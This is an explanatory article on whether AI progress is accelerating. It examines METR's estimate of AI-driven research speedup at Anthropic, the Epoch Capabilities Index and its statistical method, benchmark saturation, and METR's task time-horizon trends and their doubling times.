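# Is AI progress speeding up, and does the public know? The evidence from benchmarks, AI labs, autonomous agents and surveys

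## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually means growth in what the most capable models can do, such as answering questions correctly, writing software and finishing long jobs without help. A few companies, called frontier labs, train those models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 labs reported that their own models were doing a growing share of the research and development (R&D) behind new ones. In November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly with the help of AI. The estimate alarmed many people who work on AI safety. However, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most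 informative, and a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report "is missing too much". Other critics point to the modest results that people get when they use AI for real work.

### Three claims

The dispute mixes three separate claims: that AI capabilities are improving faster than they used to, that AI itself is causing the speedup, and that the public underestimates what is happening.

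Progress can speed up without any help from AI, for example if a lab buys chips faster, hires more people, finds new data or discovers a better way of training. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers these rival explanations for the faster pace at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more.) METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

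If progress has not accelerated, AI cannot have caused an acceleration, but progress might still be slower without AI's help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that each new improvement in method takes more work to find than the last. AI might only offset that growing difficulty, in which case the measured pace would stay steady even though AI was contributing.

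The public can misjudge AI progress whether or not it is accelerating. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may badly underestimate today's models even if progress has been steady, and the public could overestimate an acceleration that is real. Secrecy makes mistakes more likely, though it doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the pace. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to get a sense of the pace because most research happens inside the labs.

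Anthropic's safety policy separates the first two claims. According to Cotra's summary, its threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the gain comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or some other input.

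### Speed and acceleration

Suppose the longest task a model can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need, goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, at equal intervals. Each interval adds more hours than the one before, so a chart in plain hours bends upward. But the growth rate is constant, because the length doubles every interval. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the four points lie on a straight line. Constant exponential growth like this may be very fast, but it is not accelerating on a logarithmic scale.

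Acceleration here means that the doubling time shrinks. A task length that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 8 for a doubling time of four months. Starting from one hour, the task length would reach about 11 hours after two years at the slower pace and 64 hours at the faster pace.

The meaning of phrases like "twice as fast" depends on the scale used. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the number of doublings in a year rises from 1.7 to 3, so the pace is 1.75 times the old one. The yearly growth factor rises from about 3.3 to 8, which is about 2.4 times as large. If the number of doublings in a year doubled, the doubling time would be three and a half months and the yearly growth factor would be nearly 11, the square of the original 3.3.

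Many of the figures in the dispute come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, into one number. The index has no natural unit such as hours. Analysts treat progress as steady if scores rise by the same number of points each year, and as twice as fast if they rise by twice as many. That is reasonable, but it assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

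Progress at a constant rate can still be fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks existing trends alone would probably lead in three to four years to something like artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical level at which AI outperforms people on most tasks. He thinks an acceleration could shorten that to one to two years. Someone who rejects the claim that progress is accelerating can therefore still share much of the alarm about AI.

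### A steeper slope, a jump or a laggard catching up

A chart of AI progress can turn upward because the pace has permanently increased, so that every later year brings more progress than the years before the change. It can also turn upward because of a single large advance, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared eight curves on four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, and Epoch AI judged each by how well it predicted later results not used to fit it. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models both started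 higher and climbed two to three times as steeply. However, several curves that bend upward did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

A single new model is not enough to show whether the rate of progress has changed. Todd reports that Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview appeared to make six months of progress in two on the company's own version of the ECI. He considered four explanations, including a real feedback loop, and found two more plausible than the others. One is that the jump was a fluke or reflected some catching up, and the other is that Anthropic made an unusually large increase in training compute. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, if the compute explanation is right, later models may fall back towards the slower pace once compute use returns to trend.

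So the evidence that matters came after Mythos, and outsiders could not see most of it. Thezvi grants that the publicly released models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos and no other change, but he argues that the scores of Anthropic's newer, unreleased models rule this out.

A lab that trails the leaders by six months and catches up over the course of a year makes eighteen months' worth of the leaders' progress in twelve. Its own curve is then one and a half times as steep as theirs, even if the frontier of the field moves no faster than before. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI, so this may be what happened with Mythos.

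A total can also grow faster without any of its parts speeding up. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. As Anthropic came to make up more of the total, their combined growth rate rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. The shift toward Anthropic could produce a rise like this even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

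### The choice of baseline

A claim that AI progress is "twice as fast" also needs to state the earlier period used for comparison. If an index gains 10 points in one year, 6 in the next and 12 in the third, progress in the third year is twice as fast as in the second, 20% faster than in the first, and 50% faster than the average of the first two years. A slow period just before the one being studied can make a small change look like an acceleration, and a baseline that includes some of the fast years can hide a real one.

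This happens with actual scores. Todd reports that Epoch AI found a faster trend on its index starting in early 2024, and outside estimates placed Mythos on that trend. An analyst would therefore see an acceleration when comparing 2026 with 2023, but not when starting from 2024.

METR's estimate has the same weakness. It compares Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR concedes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The choice of labs also matters. The ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's policy sets a stricter baseline than most commentary does, using the *fastest* sustained rate of the earlier period rather than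 the average. Someone still has to decide how long a rate must last to count as sustained, and when AI began to contribute substantially.

### How labs build a model

Whether AI could be causing the acceleration depends on what AI development involves. A lab starts with pretraining, in which a training program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

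Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as with code that must pass tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Researchers test new ideas on small models before trying them on the largest ones. They change the design, the data or the settings, and keep what works. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and these experiments all use computing power, or "compute", which means specialised chips and the time to run them. A lab can improve its models by using more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Cotra notes that Anthropic has called such methods "compute multipliers".

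Coding agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human input, can help wherever this work is done in code, which is most of it. An Economist article carried by Mint describes the job as fitting together layers of bought-in software, debugging machines and adjusting the settings of a training run until the results look sound. AI can already do much of this with little supervision. Joe Spisak, a researcher at the New York lab Reflection AI, says in the same article that a frontier model can increasingly take a rough idea, design an experiment, test it on a toy model and produce a plan for running it at full scale. Negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers is likely to remain a human job for longer.

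The article's best example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works for Anthropic. He had built Nanochat, a small chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and had cut its training time by hand to just over two hours on eight chips. In March 2026 he gave the job to an agent. It cut the time to one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to one hour and 39 minutes after five more days, 18% less than he had managed. The agent did this by making ordinary changes he had missed, such as choosing better starting values.

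This evidence is unusually clean because the agent's success can be measured with a clock. But the task also favoured the agent, which had a single number to reduce and a training run short enough to repeat many times, whereas no lab can repeat its largest training run every two hours.

### From AI use to better models

The argument that AI speeds up AI progress has four steps. Researchers use AI, which helps each of them work faster. The lab's research as a whole then speeds up, and so the models improve faster. Some of the gain is usually lost between one step and the next.

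Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes it five times as fast. Work that used to take a week now takes 68% of one, so the researcher is only about 1.5 times as productive. Even instantaneous coding would raise that to just 1.7 or so. Researchers must then wait for compute to test their ideas, and better models come from more training compute as well as better methods.

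In the published estimates, overall progress speeds up much less than the staff's own work does. When Mythos appeared, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about four times, which the company estimated would less than double the overall rate of progress. Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and thought this would multiply the overall rate by only about 1.2.

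By October the staff's average answer had reached about 12 times, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, while METR estimated that the company's progress had doubled in speed. These numbers are compatible because the first refers to researchers' labour and the second to the company's overall progress. Using a simple economic model, Cotra estimates that doubling the speed of progress would require researchers' labour to speed up perhaps ten times. That is close to the staff's average, but the match should not carry much weight, because she calls her figure very uncertain and METR treats the staff polls as very weak evidence, Infobae notes.

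Different evidence bears on different links. Usage logs and the share of code written by AI establish the first link, that researchers use AI, but little else. The best evidence on the speed of individual work comes from experiments that time people with and without AI. Staff surveys are weaker evidence for the same link. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and added that people are poor at giving calibrated answers to such surveys.

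Public evidence is thinnest on whether a lab's research as a whole is moving faster, because the relevant records are inside the companies. Economic models can help estimate this, but only with assumptions. Benchmarks and measures of task length track how the models improve, but they cannot by themselves separate AI's help from other causes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. None of this evidence shows what the public knows, and finding that out requires asking people what they have heard and what they have tried.

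## Benchmark records and combined capability scores

Comparing models' scores on the same test is the most direct way to measure the pace of AI progress, but it works only until the test saturates, when the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer show which is better. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Measuring a longer trend requires combining many benchmarks, and much of the argument about acceleration depends on how analysts combine them.

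### The limits of a single benchmark

Scores on a single benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve. At first almost every task is too hard, and even large improvements in the models leave scores near zero. Scores then climb quickly and flatten again near the top, where only the hardest tasks remain. Suppose the ability of the best model rises by the same amount every year and its scores run 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The yearly gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. Someone who saw only three consecutive scores could conclude that progress was speeding up or slowing down, depending on whether they saw the first three or the last three.

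The curve does not always run from 0% to 100%. Guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between range and precision. A benchmark whose questions are similar in difficulty separates models sharply, but only within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widens that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the scores are noisier.

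FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

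The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which fixed errors in 42% of all its problems and has 43 problems in Tier 4 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A wrong answer key can make a right answer count as wrong, so the early scores may be too low. But the correction explains little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a model that scored 5% on the whole set would have scored only about 9% on the rest.

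The ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules, have needed replacing too. The first version came out in November 2019 and was followed by ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. People can solve all of ARC-AGI-3, but the best frontier model scored only 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 and 97.5% on the first version.

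GPT-6 Astra then received two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day in September. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the task to a model and handles its outputs. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model has available. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Both scores came from the same model, but on a chart of records the 37-point difference could be mistaken for months of progress.

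Even the like-for-like rise, from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, is hard to interpret. Models may have improved very quickly, or the tasks may be so close in difficulty that a modest improvement is enough to solve most of them at once. Determining which explanation is right requires knowing how the same models did on other tests.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI does this with a method that Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted from the statistics of exams. It gives each model *m* one number for its ability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

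score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the logistic curve, the S-shape described above. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1, and 98% if the slope is 4. So a benchmark with a steep slope can go from hard to nearly solved after a small gain in ability.

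Benchmarks taken by different models can be placed on one scale. For example, suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1, and the easy one's difficulty is set at 0.

1. Model P scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0.
2. Model Q scores 88% on the easy benchmark. The formula gives 88% when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, so Q's ability is 2.
3. Q also takes the hard benchmark and scores 27%, which is what a model one unit below the difficulty would get. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore 3.
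4. Model R takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, one unit above its difficulty, so R's ability is 4.

R is four units better than P. The two were never tested on the same benchmark, but they can be compared because Q was tested on both. R would have scored 98% on the easy benchmark, only 10 percentage points more than Q, even though R is as far ahead of Q as Q is ahead of P.

In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the formula can place a new benchmark only once at least two models of different ability have results on it. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. The calculation did not use release dates, yet the record rose in a nearly straight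 line over time, at about 0.55 units a year.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Only the differences between models' scores could be meaningful, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

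The yearly rate does not depend on a handful of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also looked for signs that labs tune their models to well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that labs publicise than on others, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size.

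A single number hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. The problem is worse when the comparison includes people, because some tasks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities.

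### The break in 2024

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the record-setting models' scores on their scale. The best fit had a bend in April 2024, where the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold. When they tried the procedure on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

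Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines the trend more closely, using four years of data up to December 2025. The best-fitting bend again fell in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it. That is 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to 90% faster. To test this result, Epoch AI refitted the lines to thousands of random samples of its data. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 in the middle 90% of samples. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of samples, even after a penalty for their greater flexibility. The data therefore favour a faster pace after April 2024, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Epoch AI also did not test the two lines against a smooth upward curve.

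The date seems too early, because the change is usually credited to reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. The method may explain the gap. It requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump, and the steeper line has to start early to reach the later scores. In Epoch AI's newer data, published in September 2026, with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross in about February 2024, months before any reasoning model existed.

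Epoch AI's April 2026 report allowed for such a jump and found an acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can finish, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the curves mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. It reached similar conclusions when it redid the analysis in ways that keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

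A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and because labs have not concentrated their recent training on that kind of work. If so, the result supports Epoch AI's warning that the speedup may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a real speedup.

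### The public frontier since 2024

Even if progress accelerated in 2024, the public record shows little sign that it accelerated again in 2026, when labs began to report that AI was doing much of their research. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The first model on the faster trend, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6. GPT-5 reached 150 eleven months later, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. The average pace was 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

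Epoch AI fitted its line before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the model's score tests the line's prediction. The line predicted a record of 165.3 for Astra's release day, with a 90% range from 162 to 170.8. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the model's score as 167, slightly above the prediction and within the range. From GPT-5 to Astra, the pace is about 16 points a year.

Over short periods, progress can look slower or faster than it is. No model beat Claude Fable 5 for almost three months, and by the end of August the record was 2.5 points below the trend. An analyst who reported a slowdown that week could have reported an acceleration a week later.

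The same uncertainty could hide a real change. If the pace doubled, the record would rise above the old trend by a little over one point a month. The top of Epoch AI's range was 5.5 points above the trend in early September, so a doubling that began in May could still have produced a record inside the range. The public index also leaves out unreleased models, which Anthropic scores on its own version of the index, the AECI. The steady trend is therefore good evidence that the best public models did not start improving twice as fast in 2025 or early 2026, but weak evidence about the summer of 2026 or about unreleased models.

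### Whether a point is always worth the same

All these rates assume that a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability supports this assumption. He points out that discussing speed requires a scale with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius. Test scores mostly give only a ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

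The ECI gets its equal steps from the logistic curve, which makes a gain from 50% to 88% on a benchmark twice as large as a gain from 27% to 50%. With a straight line, the first gain is only 1.65 times the second. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines, cut off at 0% and 100%, and these fit the scores about equally well, so the data do little to settle which shape to use.

Lewis accepts that this choice would not change the broad picture much. He worries more about the benchmarks, which people design to distinguish between the models available at the time. The bend in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The formula is supposed to allow for steeper slopes, but it can do so reliably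 only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Otherwise, the effect of adding new benchmarks can be mistaken for a change in the models.

Epoch AI says the scale is linear in theory, so a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" wherever it occurs. But on an extended version of the original scale, models may have gained twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues, in a passage that Lewis quotes, suggest that sparse data on the early models may explain this mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller.

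A better reply to Lewis is that the change was sudden. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight trend into a gentle curve, but it cannot create a sharp corner. To produce a sharp corner in 2024, the stretching would have to change abruptly at exactly the level models had reached that year, and the scales of other measures would have to do the same at the matching level.

The reply is valid but limited, and the evidence is not strong enough to establish a sharp bend. Several smoothly rising curves predicted the results nearly as well as Epoch AI's pair of lines. Lewis's account of the new benchmarks also gives a reason the scale itself might bend in 2024. He argues that METR's measure has a similar break where short tasks give way to longer ones, so its agreement with the ECI may come from a shared flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose character did not change in 2024, showed no bend.

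Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may separate models better, and the formula may correctly account for this. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested on them score near the top. He did not refit the index on older or newer benchmarks alone because he thought the data would probably be too sparse to reveal a bend, even a real one.

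Some claims depend only on the order of the models' scores, so they hold however the scale is stretched. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, while GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning, came out two months later and scored 137.6. The margins of error do not overlap, so reasoning models did move ahead of models without reasoning on this collection of benchmarks.

The claim that the frontier moved 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 depends on the index's scale. If each point above that month's level counted as 0.54 of a point, the trend lines before and after that month would become one line, and no model would change rank. The steady pace since 2024 depends on the scale just as much. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line in points becomes a steep upward curve in hours. Lewis allows that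 some scales are more sensible than others, and a mild adjustment would not erase a very large change of pace. But with a ratio between 1.3 and 3.1, a moderate adjustment could matter.

The frontier reaches each level only once, so comparing its speed now with its speed in the past means comparing different parts of the scale. But two labs can cover the same part, and the time each takes is then a fair measure of their relative speed on any scale. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched the score that GPT-5 had set three and a half months earlier, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a new record. Anthropic's released models therefore covered in six and a half months a range that took the public frontier ten months. The ratio of about one and a half is rough, because the scores have errors of a few points, and it may show only that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.

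## How long a task AI can finish

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, human working time. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR published its first horizons in March 2025, and its chart of them is now perhaps the best-known picture of AI progress. The horizon now seems to double about twice as fast as it did in the years before 2025. Critics have found many faults in the measure, but not all of them affect the evidence for this speedup.

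### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a task AI can finish, using 170 tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times as fast, takes eight hours.

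1. Time people on the tasks. METR recruited professionals with about five years of experience on average and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating each other's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For attempts of one hour and four hours, it is two hours.
2. Run AI models on the same tasks. Each of 13 models attempted each task about eight times, with tools for writing code and running commands. A program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
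3. For each model, fit a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can finish works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They are in METR's set, where the logarithm of the time people took accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success across tasks.

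The curve is the same logistic S-shape that the ECI uses, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time people take, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1. On a 15-minute task, *t*/*h* is 0.25 and the predicted success rate is 1/1.25, or 80%. On a four-hour task the rate is 1/5, or 20%, and on an eight-hour task it is 1/9, or 11%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, had similar horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%.

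The logistic curve is convenient, but it does not explain why models fail at long tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. They differ more on tasks far beyond the horizon. For a model with a one-hour horizon, exponential decay predicts a 0.4% success rate on an eight-hour task, compared with 11% for the logistic curve in the example above. A horizon is therefore a better guide to tasks near that length than to much longer ones.

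### What a horizon of one hour means

A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take people an hour. METR ignores how long the model takes, which may be a few minutes. A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do every task that takes a person an hour, or half of the work in anyone's job.

The answer also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make some real fixes to METR's own software. The contractors, who first had to learn how the code worked, took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models performed as their time horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times. So an hour on METR's scale is closer to an hour of work for a skilled newcomer, which someone who knows the code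 might finish in 3 to 12 minutes.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites earlier work by METR that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the relationship is weak, a time horizon in hours means little, even if models are improving quickly.

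### The change in doubling time

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025, with a margin of error of 171 to 249 days. The latest models were above this trend, and when Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, the doubling time fell to 104 days. They did not rely on the faster figure because it came from so few models.

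In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Source | Models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 104 days | 11 times |
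| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is still more than six months because a straight line averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones. METR did not retest the oldest models, so it combined their earlier results with its new results for the other models. A straight line fits this combined series slightly less well than it fitted the old one, as expected if the trend has become steeper.

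METR later corrected a modelling error that had made the horizons of recent models up to 20% too long. The correction has little effect on the trend, because horizons double about eight times in two years at a doubling time of 89 days, and a 20% cut at the end removes about a third of one doubling.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at what the newer models do better. Repeating an action that did not work caused 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, the first OpenAI reasoning model in METR's series. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early. A model that recovers from its mistakes can get through many more steps, so this one improvement may lengthen the horizon a great deal.

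*METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, for which labs were rapidly increasing compute from a low starting point. This explanation doesn't require AI to have contributed to the research. The paper predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning already uses a sizable share of compute and labs can no longer expand it so quickly.

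### How large an error would have to be

Many objections to METR's chart are about how long the horizons are rather than how quickly they grow. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would lower the line on a logarithmic chart but leave its slope unchanged. An error creates a false acceleration only if it inflates newer models' horizons more than older models'.

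*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, which is a doubling every 6.3 months. METR's January table gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the horizon then doubled three times in 11 months, or once every 3.7 months. At the earlier pace, it would have reached only about 134 minutes. By this rough calculation, the acceleration would disappear only if METR had overestimated Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of 2.4 relative to o1's.

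The human times are one possible source of error. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of its peers. Tasks typically have about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks in the January set, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and including them lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because these changes affected old and new models alike.

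That analysis does not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish sooner than typical professionals and make the long tasks look shorter than they are. If METR did, correcting for this bias would lengthen the horizons of the best models most, so it would probably make the acceleration larger.

### The 50% standard

*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) calls a 50% success rate on six-hour tasks essentially useless, because the chance of success falls sharply when a project needs several such tasks in a row. A project of three tasks would succeed only 12.5% of the time. If the success rate per task were 80%, it would still succeed only about half the time.

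This is a good reason not to read the 50% horizon as the length of task that people can safely hand over. It matters less for judging the pace of progress, because Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, though much shorter, doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as often as the 50% horizon. They estimated that the 50% horizon was five times as long as the 80% horizon. With that gap, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon at the old pace, or about nine months after if horizons double every four months.

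However, the two horizons have not always risen together. Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when METR first tested it, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Taken at face value, this would mean the model had improved at long tasks without becoming more reliable at short ones.

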